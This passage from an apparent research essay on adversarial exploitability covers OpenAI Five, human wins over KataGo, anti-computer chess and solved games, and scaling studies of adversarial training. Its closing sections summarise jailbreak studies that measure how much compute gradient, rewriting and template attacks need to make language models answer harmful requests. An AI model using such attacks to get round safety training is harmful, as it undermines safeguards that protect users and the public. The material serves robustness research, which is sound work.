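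Berner and colleagues counted a game as a win for the agent if the humans abandoned it, which happened 3,140 times. The humans were probably losing in many of these games, but some teams left before play had properly begun. The agent won 4,075 of the other 4,117 games, or 99.0%, so excluding the abandoned games makes little difference to the result.

The losses were unevenly spread. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games. The other 28 winning teams therefore shared 32 wins, which means that between them they repeated a win only four times. (Engadget also reports that three other teams won three games in a row, but that would require at least six repeat wins.)

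The most successful team, with ten wins, may have found an exploit, or it may just have been very good. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains that the agent did not learn during the event, so teams could repeat whatever had worked, but it doesn't describe their tactics. The winners were strong players. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* puts the average rating of the 115 people who beat the agent at 6,500, and according to ONE Esports the first winners were a professional team from Thailand.

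Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. The results support him, because a simple trick would probably have spread quickly among players who were sharing what they learned, and many more teams would have won repeatedly. But the teams averaged only 2.3 games each, far fewer than the 50 N0tail had wanted.

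Berner and colleagues also trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch using the final version of the game and of their training system. It used about 20% as much compute as OpenAI Five and won more than 98% of games against it. Rerun was probably just a better player, since it learned by ordinary self-play and not by training against OpenAI Five, so the small amount of compute it needed is not good evidence that OpenAI Five was easy to exploit. The result does show that OpenAI Five was still far from perfect play and that a developer could overtake it with much less compute by using what was learned the first time.

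### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one. People using the cyclic attack had beaten KataGo several years earlier, though in a very different way. *PC Gamer* was therefore wrong to report, in *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, that Shin was the first human to defeat it.

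Shin started with two stones on the board, a two-stone handicap. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), KataGo ran on four graphics cards, had 20 seconds for each move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours, followed by 30 seconds a move. In practice games, he had never beaten KataGo with two extra stones, only with three.

He lost the first game. KataGo's third move surprised him so much that he felt his preparation was now useless. He tried to avoid fighting, but a small mistake at move 90 forced him to attack a group of KataGo's stones, and the attack failed.

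In the second game, Shin chose the Flying Dagger, the complicated opening that early Go networks handled badly, though not for that reason. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that he wanted to settle a large part of the board early, so that KataGo would have less room to catch up. He aimed to protect the lead of about 17 points that his two extra stones gave him, and he won by 4.5 points after 299 moves. 강's *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'* (2026) reports that he won the third game by 11.5 points.

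He won the second and third games by less than the lead his handicap gave him. By this rough measure, KataGo gained about 12.5 points on him in the second game and 5.5 in the third, so he would probably have lost both without the handicap. The match therefore measures the ordinary gap in strength between KataGo and the best human, which seems to be around two stones under these conditions, though three games are too few for a precise estimate.

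Shin won by playing good, cautious Go and giving KataGo few chances to catch up. His match provides no evidence of an exploit, and it doesn't show that KataGo has become harder to exploit either, because his plan didn't test that. By contrast, Kellin Pelrine, a much weaker player, used the cyclic attack to beat a KataGo bot even after giving it nine extra stones.

### Ke Jie's remark

In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said during a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. His remarks are reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-uploaded article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Ke described researchers who had set a very weak program against a strong one and then found that humans could win the same way. He said the human plays chaotically and the program follows along until it loses, even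 when it is given nine handicap stones. He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about this method.

Ke's remark is testimony rather than a match result, and the article doesn't give a game record, name the program or say that he has won this way himself. His description closely matches the published attacks on KataGo, including the nine-stone handicap, so he was probably referring to them. If so, his remark isn't independent evidence that the weakness still exists in the newest programs.

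His claim about AlphaGo is plausible, because several later programs that learned in a similar way misjudge circular groups, but nobody has tested it. "Pretending to be stupid" is a misleading description of the method, since a player who made random bad moves would lose.

### Exploits that matches can miss

The one-against-one Dota 2 bot is clear evidence that people can find some exploits without special tools. Public matches are much weaker evidence of how common exploits are, because only a few agents have played in public and their developers could withdraw them at any time. OpenAI announced OpenAI Five's retirement from competition before Arena opened, so players had only the event's four days to build on what the winning teams had learned.

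An agent with no known losses may also have an exploit that is hard to find. Suppose one team in 1,000 would discover a certain trick during an event like Arena. If the teams search independently, the chance that all 3,193 miss it is

(1 − 1/1,000)^3,193 ≈ 4%.

If only one team in 5,000 would discover the trick, the chance that every team misses it rises to about 53%. A large public event is therefore good evidence against easy exploits but weak evidence against rarer ones. Once somebody publishes a trick, other players can use it without discovering it themselves, which is how the cyclic attack spread among Go players.

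## Chess engines and solved games

Chess offers the best historical support for the view that exploitable weaknesses are temporary. For about twenty years, skilled players beat strong chess engines by steering games into positions that the engines misjudged. The last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions was in 2005. But programmers wrote most of the rules those engines used to judge positions, so the weaknesses of learned agents may not be temporary.

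### Anti-computer chess

A traditional engine searches possible moves and replies to a limited depth, measured in plies (one ply is one player's move). It then scores the positions it reaches, mainly by adding up the values of the pieces. In its basic form, this search skips only lines that provably can't affect the choice of move, so it rarely misses a short combination. But an engine that searches 10 plies ahead won't detect a plan whose results appear only after 12. Hans Berliner named this the horizon effect in 1973.

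Anti-computer players blocked the centre with pawns, which left little to calculate, and slowly prepared an attack further ahead than the engine could search. They could also build a fortress, a position that the stronger side can't break into even with extra pieces. According to a blog post by Leela Chess Zero (2018), the project behind a leading learned engine, early programs shuffled their pieces at random in closed positions and were especially bad at fortresses.

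David Levy, a Scottish master who specialised in this style, beat the reigning computer champion, Cray Blitz, 4–0 in April 1984. In December 1989 he lost 4–0 to a newer machine, Deep Thought.

The style still worked against the best engines in the early 2000s. In October 2002, world champion Vladimir Kramnik played eight games against Deep Fritz in Bahrain. The developers had frozen the program and given him a copy to practise against for several months, much as Wang and colleagues' attacker could practise against a frozen KataGo. Kramnik won the second and third games by playing quietly for long-term advantages. He lost the fifth through a blunder and the sixth after a risky sacrifice, and the match ended 4–4. In November 2003, Garry Kasparov won a game against X3D Fritz by locking the pawns together, which left the program moving its pieces back and forth with no useful plan.

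IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was harder to exploit. IBM's team could change the program between games, and Kasparov had no access to its recent games. He chose unusual openings so that Deep Blue couldn't rely on its stored opening moves, but this left him in positions that didn't suit him either.

### The last win under normal conditions

In November 2005, three former world champions played 12 games against the engines Hydra, Junior and Fritz in Bilbao. Each player had two hours for the first 40 moves and one hour for the rest. The engines won five games, drew six and lost one, when Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz on November 21.

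That game was a mixed success for anti-computer play. *Bilbao*, the match arbiter's report (Levy, 2005), describes how Fritz gave up a pawn in the opening for faster development, in a kind of position where this isn't a good trade. Ponomariov had a clear advantage until he advanced a pawn, forgetting that Fritz could capture it en passant. Fritz was then winning, but at move 39 it played a bishop move that looked decisive and actually lost. Its operator resigned 17 plies later. Even then, counting the pieces would not have shown that Fritz was losing, because it still had two minor pieces for a rook. Levy concluded that Fritz could not have searched deeply enough to see the loss.

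Hydra used special hardware, while Fritz ran on a notebook computer, as Friedel and Levy mention. Fritz was still a top engine. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005), it had scored 3.5 points out of 4 on a laptop against leading grandmasters the year before. ChessBase reported that the computers' only loss at that event was Junior's, to the 14-year-old Sergey Karjakin.

The other games in 2005 suggest that blocked positions were no longer enough for humans to beat programs. On November 22, two of the humans quickly reached a blocked centre, which *Wham! 2½-½ for the machines in Bilbao* (Levy, 2005) describes as a type of position that programs typically play poorly. One of them drew and the other lost in 29 moves. The next day, Ponomariov closed the position against Junior. The moves in ChessBase's *Bilbao People vs Computers* show that from move 25 to move 35 he only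 shifted one bishop between two squares, while Junior rearranged its pieces with no visible purpose. The game was a draw, although ChessBase's *8:4 final score for the machines* (2005) reports that Junior eventually played for a win and nearly lost.

Kramnik, still world champion, played Deep Fritz again in Bonn a year later and lost 4–2 (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). He again received a copy in advance. He played quiet, anti-computer chess in the first five games, drawing four and losing one because he overlooked a checkmate in one move. He needed a win in the last game, so he attacked, and lost. The style could therefore still draw against a top engine in 2006, but it no longer won.

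Locking the position did win once more under easier conditions, in a 2008 online game with three minutes per player. Hikaru Nakamura used the strategy against Rybka, then the leading engine, which gave up material to avoid a draw and lost after 271 moves.

Humans and engines have not played a major match on equal terms since 2006, so the lack of human wins partly reflects a lack of attempts. People still play engines that give them a handicap. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1, starting each game with an extra knight. But chess has no known equivalent of the cyclic attack in Go, which works even when the person gives the program a large handicap.

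### What engines do with fortresses now

Engines still misjudge some fortresses, but the consequences are usually mild. In an April 2025 game against Leela, Stockfish, the strongest open-source engine, rated its position as practically a certain win. According to The Spectator, Leela then gave up its queen to build a fortress that Stockfish's queen and rooks had no way to enter, which a human can easily see. Stockfish misjudged the fortress and drew a game it could have won, but it still won the match.

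In *CHESS#1244*, Datta discusses a locked position composed by the mathematician Roger Penrose. Black is far ahead in material but can't make progress. Engines wrongly rate the position as winning for Black, but a bad evaluation matters only if it leads to a bad move, and an engine playing White still finds the moves that hold the draw.

Another weakness involves stalemate, a draw in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. A losing opponent can sometimes force stalemate by sacrificing its last movable piece, and Stockfish could detect this too late. A Stockfish developer described this "blindspot" in the engine's search in an April 2025 note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250418-1232* (2025). The engine did not check for stalemate at the end of every line because the check took time and lowered its rating. The developers had in effect accepted a rare weakness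 in exchange for better average play, and a change that April was meant to reduce the weakness.

Stockfish 18, dated January 31, 2026 in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026), detects stalemates and evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", according to its developers, who don't give a measurement. Stockfish 19 followed in September 2026 and gained up to 44 rating points over version 18, but its release notes don't mention fortresses.

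### Why anti-computer play stopped working

Deeper search is the explanation that best fits the timing. A horizon problem disappears once the engine searches far enough ahead to see the danger. The Leela Chess Zero project put the usual search depth of engines in 2018 at more than 25 plies, which would probably have been enough to see the problem with Fritz's 2005 bishop move. A fortress is harder to detect because the position barely changes. Under the 50-move rule, the game is drawn only after each side has made 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, so a search may need to look 100 plies ahead to see that the stronger side isn't making progress.

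Learned evaluation came too late to explain the change. Stockfish added a neural network in 2020, 15 years after Ponomariov's win, and dropped its hand-written evaluation only in version 16.1. Learning may explain some of the later improvement in closed positions, since Leela recognized the 2025 fortress before Stockfish did. Stockfish now uses a network trained on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated.

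Large-scale testing also came later, and it mostly measures average strength. The system that tests changes to Stockfish uses tens of thousands of processor cores. A separate site, Next Chess Move, plays each development version 20,000 times against Stockfish 14. Suppose a weakness costs half a point in one game out of 10,000. It lowers the average score by 0.00005 points per game. If two equal engines draw 73% of their games, the standard error of the average over 20,000 games is

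0.5 × √(1 − 0.73) / √20,000 ≈ 0.0018,

or about 37 times the effect. Such a test would almost never detect the weakness, even though an opponent who knew how to reach it could do so in every game.

Years of games against opponents looking for weaknesses probably helped engines more. The Aegon tournaments in The Hague matched people against computers every year from 1986 to 1997, and the early entrants included specialists in beating computers. People won 84–60 in 1992 but lost 148½–151½ in 1997. Developers could study their engines' losses and add rules to correct the weaknesses, and the Leela Chess Zero project says that by 2018 engines had "countless rules" for judging positions. This resembles adversarial training, except that people found the weaknesses and wrote the corrections. Computers also got faster over the same years, so we can't separate the effect of the corrections from that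 of better hardware.

In chess, an engine can make several small mistakes and still draw. In a hobbyist's tournament of recent engines, SCCT (2026), the two highest-rated entries drew 73% of their games. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe but nobody has proved, then an engine that never loses has zero exploitability, because no opponent can get more than a draw, the value of the game. This holds even if the engine misjudges fortresses and draws games it could have won. In the Go experiments, by contrast, White's bonus of 6.5 points rules out ties, so any mistake that changes which side is ahead turns a win into a loss.

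Some of these causes don't carry over well to agents that rely mainly on learned judgement. The margin for draws is a property of the game. Deep search needs an exact model of the rules and works best when a mistake leads to a visible loss within the number of moves it can search. KataGo also has an exact model, but the losses in the cyclic attack are often too many moves ahead for its search to find. Tseng and colleagues found that this was still true after training on circular positions.

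Hostile testing carries over from chess engines to learned agents, since anyone can attack an agent and train it on the results. The correction is hard to generalize, because a network has to infer the rule from examples, whereas a chess programmer can write a stalemate check that applies to every position.

### The missing attack on a strong chess engine

The KataGo case showed that people's failure to find an exploit is weak evidence that none exists. The natural way to test a chess engine for exploits is to train an attacker against it.

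In an early version of their work on attacking Go agents, Timbers and colleagues trained a chess agent by the AlphaZero method and attacked copies saved at different points in its training. Their attacker learned to exploit the copy saved after 50,000 training batches but none of those saved after 100,000 or more. Three separate runs gave similar results.

This does not show that chess agents quickly become robust, because the victim was weak. With search, it could beat Stockfish at level 5 but no higher, on a scale from 0 to 20. Without search, it couldn't beat level 0. Stronger players could certainly have beaten it, so the attacker's failure shows only that the attacker did not learn how.

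Timbers and colleagues blame a lack of learning signal. Their attacker began with a randomly initialised network and never beat a competent opponent, so it had no wins to learn from. Draws made this worse. Even against an opponent that moved at random, the trained attacker drew about 10% of its chess games, whereas it won almost all of its Go games.

Wang and colleagues later solved the same problem in Go by first training their attacker against old, weak versions of KataGo. Leela's developers also publish networks from earlier in its training, so a similar curriculum looks feasible in chess. However, nobody seems to have published a trained attacker that beats Stockfish or Leela at full strength using legal moves, or a serious attempt that failed, so we don't know how much computation such an attack would take.

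### Inconsistent evaluations

There is better evidence that strong engines make mistakes even a beginner can recognise. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for pairs of positions that should have the same evaluation. For example, if a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning. Rotating or reflecting the board also doesn't change the value of a position without pawns or castling rights.

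Leela used 400 search steps per move in the tests, which is enough for superhuman play. Its evaluations run from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The table shows how often the two evaluations in a pair differed by more than a given amount.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Differed by more than 0.1 | Differed by more than 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
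| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

Large differences in Leela's estimates are rare, but some are serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, the estimate fell to zero because White could now force checkmate.

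Fluri and colleagues found these errors more easily when they searched with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the positions that had produced the largest differences. When the engine used 1,600 search steps per move, the algorithm found up to nine times as many serious inconsistencies as random sampling. An engine can therefore have a much lower error rate on random positions than on positions an attacker selects.

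More search reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. With no search, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after its own recommended move in 11.2% of positions. The rate fell to 0.2% with 400 search steps and 0.03% with 3,200.

Fluri and colleagues also found inconsistencies in Stockfish 15.1. Its older, hand-written evaluation was more consistent than its neural network when both versions had enough search to match Leela's strength, but it needed about 50 times as many search steps to do so. With the same number of steps, the hand-written evaluation was no more consistent overall, and much less consistent on rotated and reflected boards. The researchers take this as slight evidence that search mattered more than the quality of the evaluation.

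The neural version of Stockfish searched only about 81,000 positions per move in this test. On the fastest hardware, the current version can search over 500 million positions a second, so it would finish such a search in about 0.16 milliseconds. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe a later study in which deeper searches made Stockfish much more consistent. For each position, that study found a depth beyond which the differences disappeared. (The language models that Hu and colleagues tested did far worse on rotated positions.)

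Fluri and colleagues' results show that superhuman chess engines contain errors an attacker might use, but not that anyone can use them reliably. To exploit an inconsistent evaluation, an attacker would have to steer the game to a position where the error makes the engine choose a losing move, and then win from there. The researchers generated the boards without pawns artificially, and an opponent might never be able to reach them against Leela.

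### Solving a game

In some games, a program can avoid this uncertainty because researchers have found a provably perfect strategy. A weak solution guarantees the value of the game from the starting position, whatever the opponent does. A strong solution gives the best play from every legal position, including ones a perfect player would never reach.

Some small games can be solved by backward induction, which starts from the end of the game. In one such game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With one, two or three counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four left, every move leaves the opponent one, two or three, so the player to move loses. With five, six or seven left, the player to move wins by leaving four.

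| Counters left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result for the player to move | Win | Win | Win | Loss | Win | Win | Win |
| Winning number to take | 1 | 2 | 3 | None | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The table is a strong solution for piles of up to seven. An agent that always takes as many counters as it can has a weak solution for games in which it moves first with seven counters. It takes three, leaves four, and then takes whatever remains after the opponent's move, so it wins every time. But with five counters it takes three and leaves two, and with six it takes three and leaves three, so it loses both games to any competent opponent. Tests that always started from seven counters would never reveal this weakness, but it wouldn't matter if every real game also started there.

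Computers have done the same for much larger games:

| Game | Approximate number of positions | Kind of solution | Result of perfect play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | Strong | First player wins |
| Chess with up to seven pieces | 4 × 10^14 | Strong | Depends on the position |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | Weak | Draw |
| Othello | 10^28 | Weak | Draw |

James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved Connect Four in 1988. If both sides play perfectly after the opening move, the first player wins by starting in the middle column, draws by starting in either column next to it, and loses by starting anywhere else.

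Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in 2007 that they had solved checkers, after computations that began in 1989. They worked backwards to find the value of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions. They then searched forwards from the start of the game until they reached positions with known values. The proof needed about 10^14 positions, or one in five million of those in the game. A weak solution can use so few positions because it needs only one good move for the side it protects, though it must cover every reply by the opponent. Schaeffer's program Chinook became the man-machine world champion in 1994, 13 years before the proof made it possible to play with no risk of losing.

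In 2023, Hiroki Takizawa proved that Othello on the standard 8×8 board is a draw. Takizawa used a modified version of an existing Othello program, whose estimates helped select which positions to solve first. The proof depends on exact search of those positions rather than on the estimates.

Chess players use strong solutions called endgame tablebases. To build one, a computer starts from every checkmate with a given set of pieces and marks each earlier position from which a player can reach a win. It marks a position as lost if every legal move leads to a win for the opponent. It repeats these steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. An engine that consults a complete tablebase plays those endings perfectly, however strange the position. Tablebases were already affecting results by November 2005. Levy reports that in the blocked game Rustam Kasimdzhanov drew with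 Fritz, the program had begun to use its tablebases and showed a score of zero when its operator offered a draw.

These proofs remove exploitability because they cover every legal reply, including the odd moves that self-play leaves out. Calculation over the whole game brought limit hold'em close to the same result. But the full game of chess has about 10^44 positions, roughly 10^16 times as many as Othello, and Go has far more. With all 32 pieces on the board, a chess engine still relies on search and an imperfect evaluation. It is safe against people because it calculates much better than they do and because small errors in chess often don't lose the game. The history of chess therefore gives little reason to expect that learning alone would have made engines equally safe.

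## Experiments on whether scale brings robustness

Experiments can isolate the effect of scale by varying a model's size, training data or compute while keeping the rest of the method fixed. In the history of chess engines, by contrast, the effect of scale can't be separated from that of dedicated work on known weaknesses. Most of the experiments use image classifiers and language models rather than game-playing agents. They test whether larger models resist attacks better without special training, whether larger models benefit more from training on attacks, and whether the attacker or the defender gains when both use more compute.

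### Adversarial training as a minimax problem

Adversarial training of an image classifier is a contest between a developer, who chooses the classifier's parameters θ, and an attacker, who chooses a small change δ to each image:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and f_θ is the classifier. The loss L is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, and E is the average over all images. The attacker picks the most damaging change from a permitted set S, and the developer picks the parameters that keep the average loss low after those changes. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories such as cats and ships, S contains every change that shifts each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

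Suppose one set of parameters gives an average loss of 0.1 on unaltered images and 3.0 after the worst changes, while another gives 0.4 and 0.9, respectively. Ordinary training leads to the first set, and adversarial training leads to the second, which is worse on unaltered images.

Developers can't compute the worst change to an image exactly for a large network, so they approximate it with a short search for every training image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with this search takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

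### Scaling laws for image classifiers

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million computer-generated images of varying quality. They found that a simple formula predicts the loss, which in their version combines performance on altered and unaltered images. For training images of perfect quality, it is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. (E now stands for the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.) Larger networks and more data both reduce the loss, but each further increase helps less.

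The formula showed that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their amount of data. With the same compute as the previous record holder, a network less than a third as large raised accuracy under attack from 70.7% to 71.6%. Bartoldson and colleagues then used more compute and reached 73.7%. Better use of compute and greater scale both helped, but together they added only three percentage points.

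They also predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute. Reaching their estimate of human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their best network had used just over 10^21, about a billionth as many.

Part of the shortfall comes from invalid test images. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best network. Based on their answers and GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 of these images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. Assuming people would correctly label every image that did not fool the network, average human accuracy is 90.5% on the full test set. Without the 727 invalid images, people score 96.5% and the network scores 79.5%, a gap of 17 points. The human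 figures are rough because they rest on three people, and the attack was aimed at the network rather than at human vision.

Progress since then has been slow. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The table shows the best results on CIFAR-10.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' best network (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
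| Most robust model in Bunzel's comparison (2026) | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Best ordinary model | 99.5% | Not reported |
| Humans (estimate) | Not reported | 90.5% |

The gain of 1.6 points since Bartoldson and colleagues' result may be smaller than it looks. The leading model uses MeanSparse, a filter that developers add after training. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Bunzel drew on, also lists a MeanSparse model for CIFAR-100, a harder test with 100 categories. That model scored 44.8% under the standard set of attacks but only 42.3% under a different set. The leading model's CIFAR-10 score could fall in the same way. But the CIFAR-10 models in the comparison date from 2018 to 2024, so better ones may exist.

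The most robust model is also about six points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary one. Different network designs probably account for some of this gap. All the robust models for this test average 12 points below the best ordinary model, but only 7.6 points below ordinary models with the same or similar designs. On ImageNet, which uses larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the ten most robust models average 77.9% on unaltered images, while the best ordinary model scores 91%.

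### Larger language models without special training

The broadest study of language models comes from FAR.AI, a research organisation whose staff also worked on the KataGo attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested ten models from the Pythia family (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and several from the newer Qwen2.5 family (0.5 billion to 14 billion). They trained the models to answer questions with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. The attacks added a short string of text to the input without changing the correct answer. The attack success rate is the share of inputs that a model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

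Larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to pick the longer of two words. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed.

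The attacker's results were much more regular. Let ρ be the attack success rate and κ the compute spent on attacking one input, as a share of the compute used for the model's original training. Howe and colleagues found that the odds of success, ρ/(1 − ρ), grow roughly as

ρ/(1 − ρ) = c·κ^a

where c and a depend on the model and the task. If a is 2, doubling the attack's compute multiplies the odds by four, which raises a success rate of 10% to about 31%. A smaller a means that the attacker gets less from each doubling.

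In a February 2025 version of the study, Howe and colleagues also estimated how *a* changes with model size in the Pythia family. The last column shows the share of the variation in *a* that model size explains.

| Task | Change in a when the model is ten times larger | Variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | −0.42 | 78% |
| Choosing the more helpful conversation | −0.33 | 80% |
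| Choosing the more harmless conversation | −0.24 | 18% |
| Spam | −0.08 | 9% |
| Comparing passwords | −0.02 | 0% |
| Comparing word lengths | +0.07 | 2% |

Only the film review and helpfulness tasks show a strong trend. On film reviews, the fit predicts that *a* falls from 2 to 1.58 for a model ten times larger. Doubling the attacker's compute would then raise a 10% success rate to 25% rather than 31%. This is a small improvement for a model that takes ten times as much compute to run. For Qwen2.5 and for a different attack, the fitted changes in *a* range from −0.46 to +0.25, so scale alone sometimes helped the defender and sometimes the attacker.

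### Training larger language models on attacks

Adversarial training had a much larger and more consistent effect than model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the model, added 200 attacked inputs to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary inputs. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same or improved, unlike in the image experiments.

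Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more total compute because each round takes more compute on a larger model. They did not improve faster relative to their starting robustness, so large models that were more robust before training kept their lead but did not extend it.

Model size helped more when the attack changed. The researchers trained models on attacks that added text at the end of the input, then tested them with the text inserted slightly earlier. On some tasks the large models kept most of their robustness, while the small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the text came at the beginning, the defence did not transfer reliably at any model size. The repaired versions of KataGo had a similar problem with variations on known attacks.

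### When attackers and defenders both double their compute

Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. In the Pythia results for spam, this compute grows roughly as D^s, where D is the compute used for adversarial training and s is below 1 for every model size they studied. When the defender doubles its adversarial training compute, the attacker can therefore keep the same success rate with less than double the compute.

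They don't give a single value for s, so suppose it is 0.5. When the defender doubles its compute, the attacker needs only √2, or about 1.41, times as much as before. If the attacker also doubles its compute, it has 1.41 times what it needs. With a at 1.5, the odds of success rise by a factor of

1.41^1.5 ≈ 1.68

and the success rate rises from 2% to 3.3%. If both sides keep doubling and the exponents don't change, the attack succeeds about 79% of the time after ten doublings. The attacker gains from equal doublings whenever s is below 1, and the size of the gain depends on the assumed values.

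This calculation keeps the size of the model fixed. Adversarial training is more effective on larger models, relative to the compute used for their original training. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, though they haven't observed this. In an earlier talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), co-author Adam Gleave said that doubling adversarial training also doubles the compute needed for an attack. The team's later analysis was slightly less favorable to defenders, finding that the compute needed for an attack less than doubles.

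Gleave also pointed out that the defender has to use orders of magnitude more compute than the attacker. However, the defender's compute is used once to protect against every attack, while the attacker's is for a single input. If adversarial training takes 10,000 times as much compute as one attack, the two sides have used the same amount after 10,000 attacks. The comparison is worse for the defender when a single successful attack does serious harm.

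Measuring an attack as a share of the original training compute can also mislead. The Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of text, so a model ten times larger took ten times as much compute both to train and to query. Developers of newer models often increase the amount of text as well. If the model and the text both grow tenfold, training takes 100 times as much compute, but each query takes only ten times as much. An attack that needs the same number of queries then takes ten times as much compute, while its share of the training compute falls by a factor of ten.

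### Newer tests with harmful requests

Later studies test whether attackers can get a language model to answer harmful requests that it should refuse. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute three kinds of attack need to succeed on half of these requests. The table gives their results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

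| Kind of attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the model's internal gradients | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| Another language model rewrites the request | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Uses ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |

The first attack needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest. But the largest model has 14 times as many parameters, so most of the increase comes from the extra compute that each query takes. The template attack needed only 2.8 times as much compute against the largest model, and with ten attempts it still succeeded on 94% of requests, compared with 99% for the smallest. An attacker can choose the method that needs the least compute, so the extra size gave little protection.

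Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, after successive stages of training. The template attack succeeded on every request to the original model and on 50% after training on example answers. The rate then rose to 67% after training on human preferences and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Further training for other purposes can therefore undo earlier gains in robustness.

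Safety training had mixed effects. Against a safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B, another small model, the attack that rewrites requests succeeded 75% of the time, down from 98%, but the gradient attack succeeded 67% of the time, up from 36%. Work on robustness can make a model more vulnerable to an attack that its developers did not target.

A larger comparison gives more support to the idea that capable models are harder to attack. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of language models. One model in each pair tried to persuade the other to answer harmful requests. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

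Panfilov and colleagues predict that human testers will become less effective as models improve. This would help against attackers whose ability stays fixed, but new models can also serve as better attackers. If attackers and targets improve equally, the gap between them stays the same. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their capability, as measured by exam scores, predicted, and the researchers attribute this to heavy safety training. The study covers only attackers that use general skill at persuasion, unlike the attacker that beats KataGo by exploiting one particular weakness.

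A model can also use more compute when it answers, by reasoning for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that longer reasoning made two OpenAI models more robust to a variety of attacks, without any adversarial training. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero, with important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) confirms the benefit for smaller open models against some attacks, but finds that longer reasoning makes models less robust when attackers can read it. Some weaknesses remain even when the reasoning is hidden. In Go, more search helped KataGo but did not stop the attack.

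### Adversarial refinement or a better model

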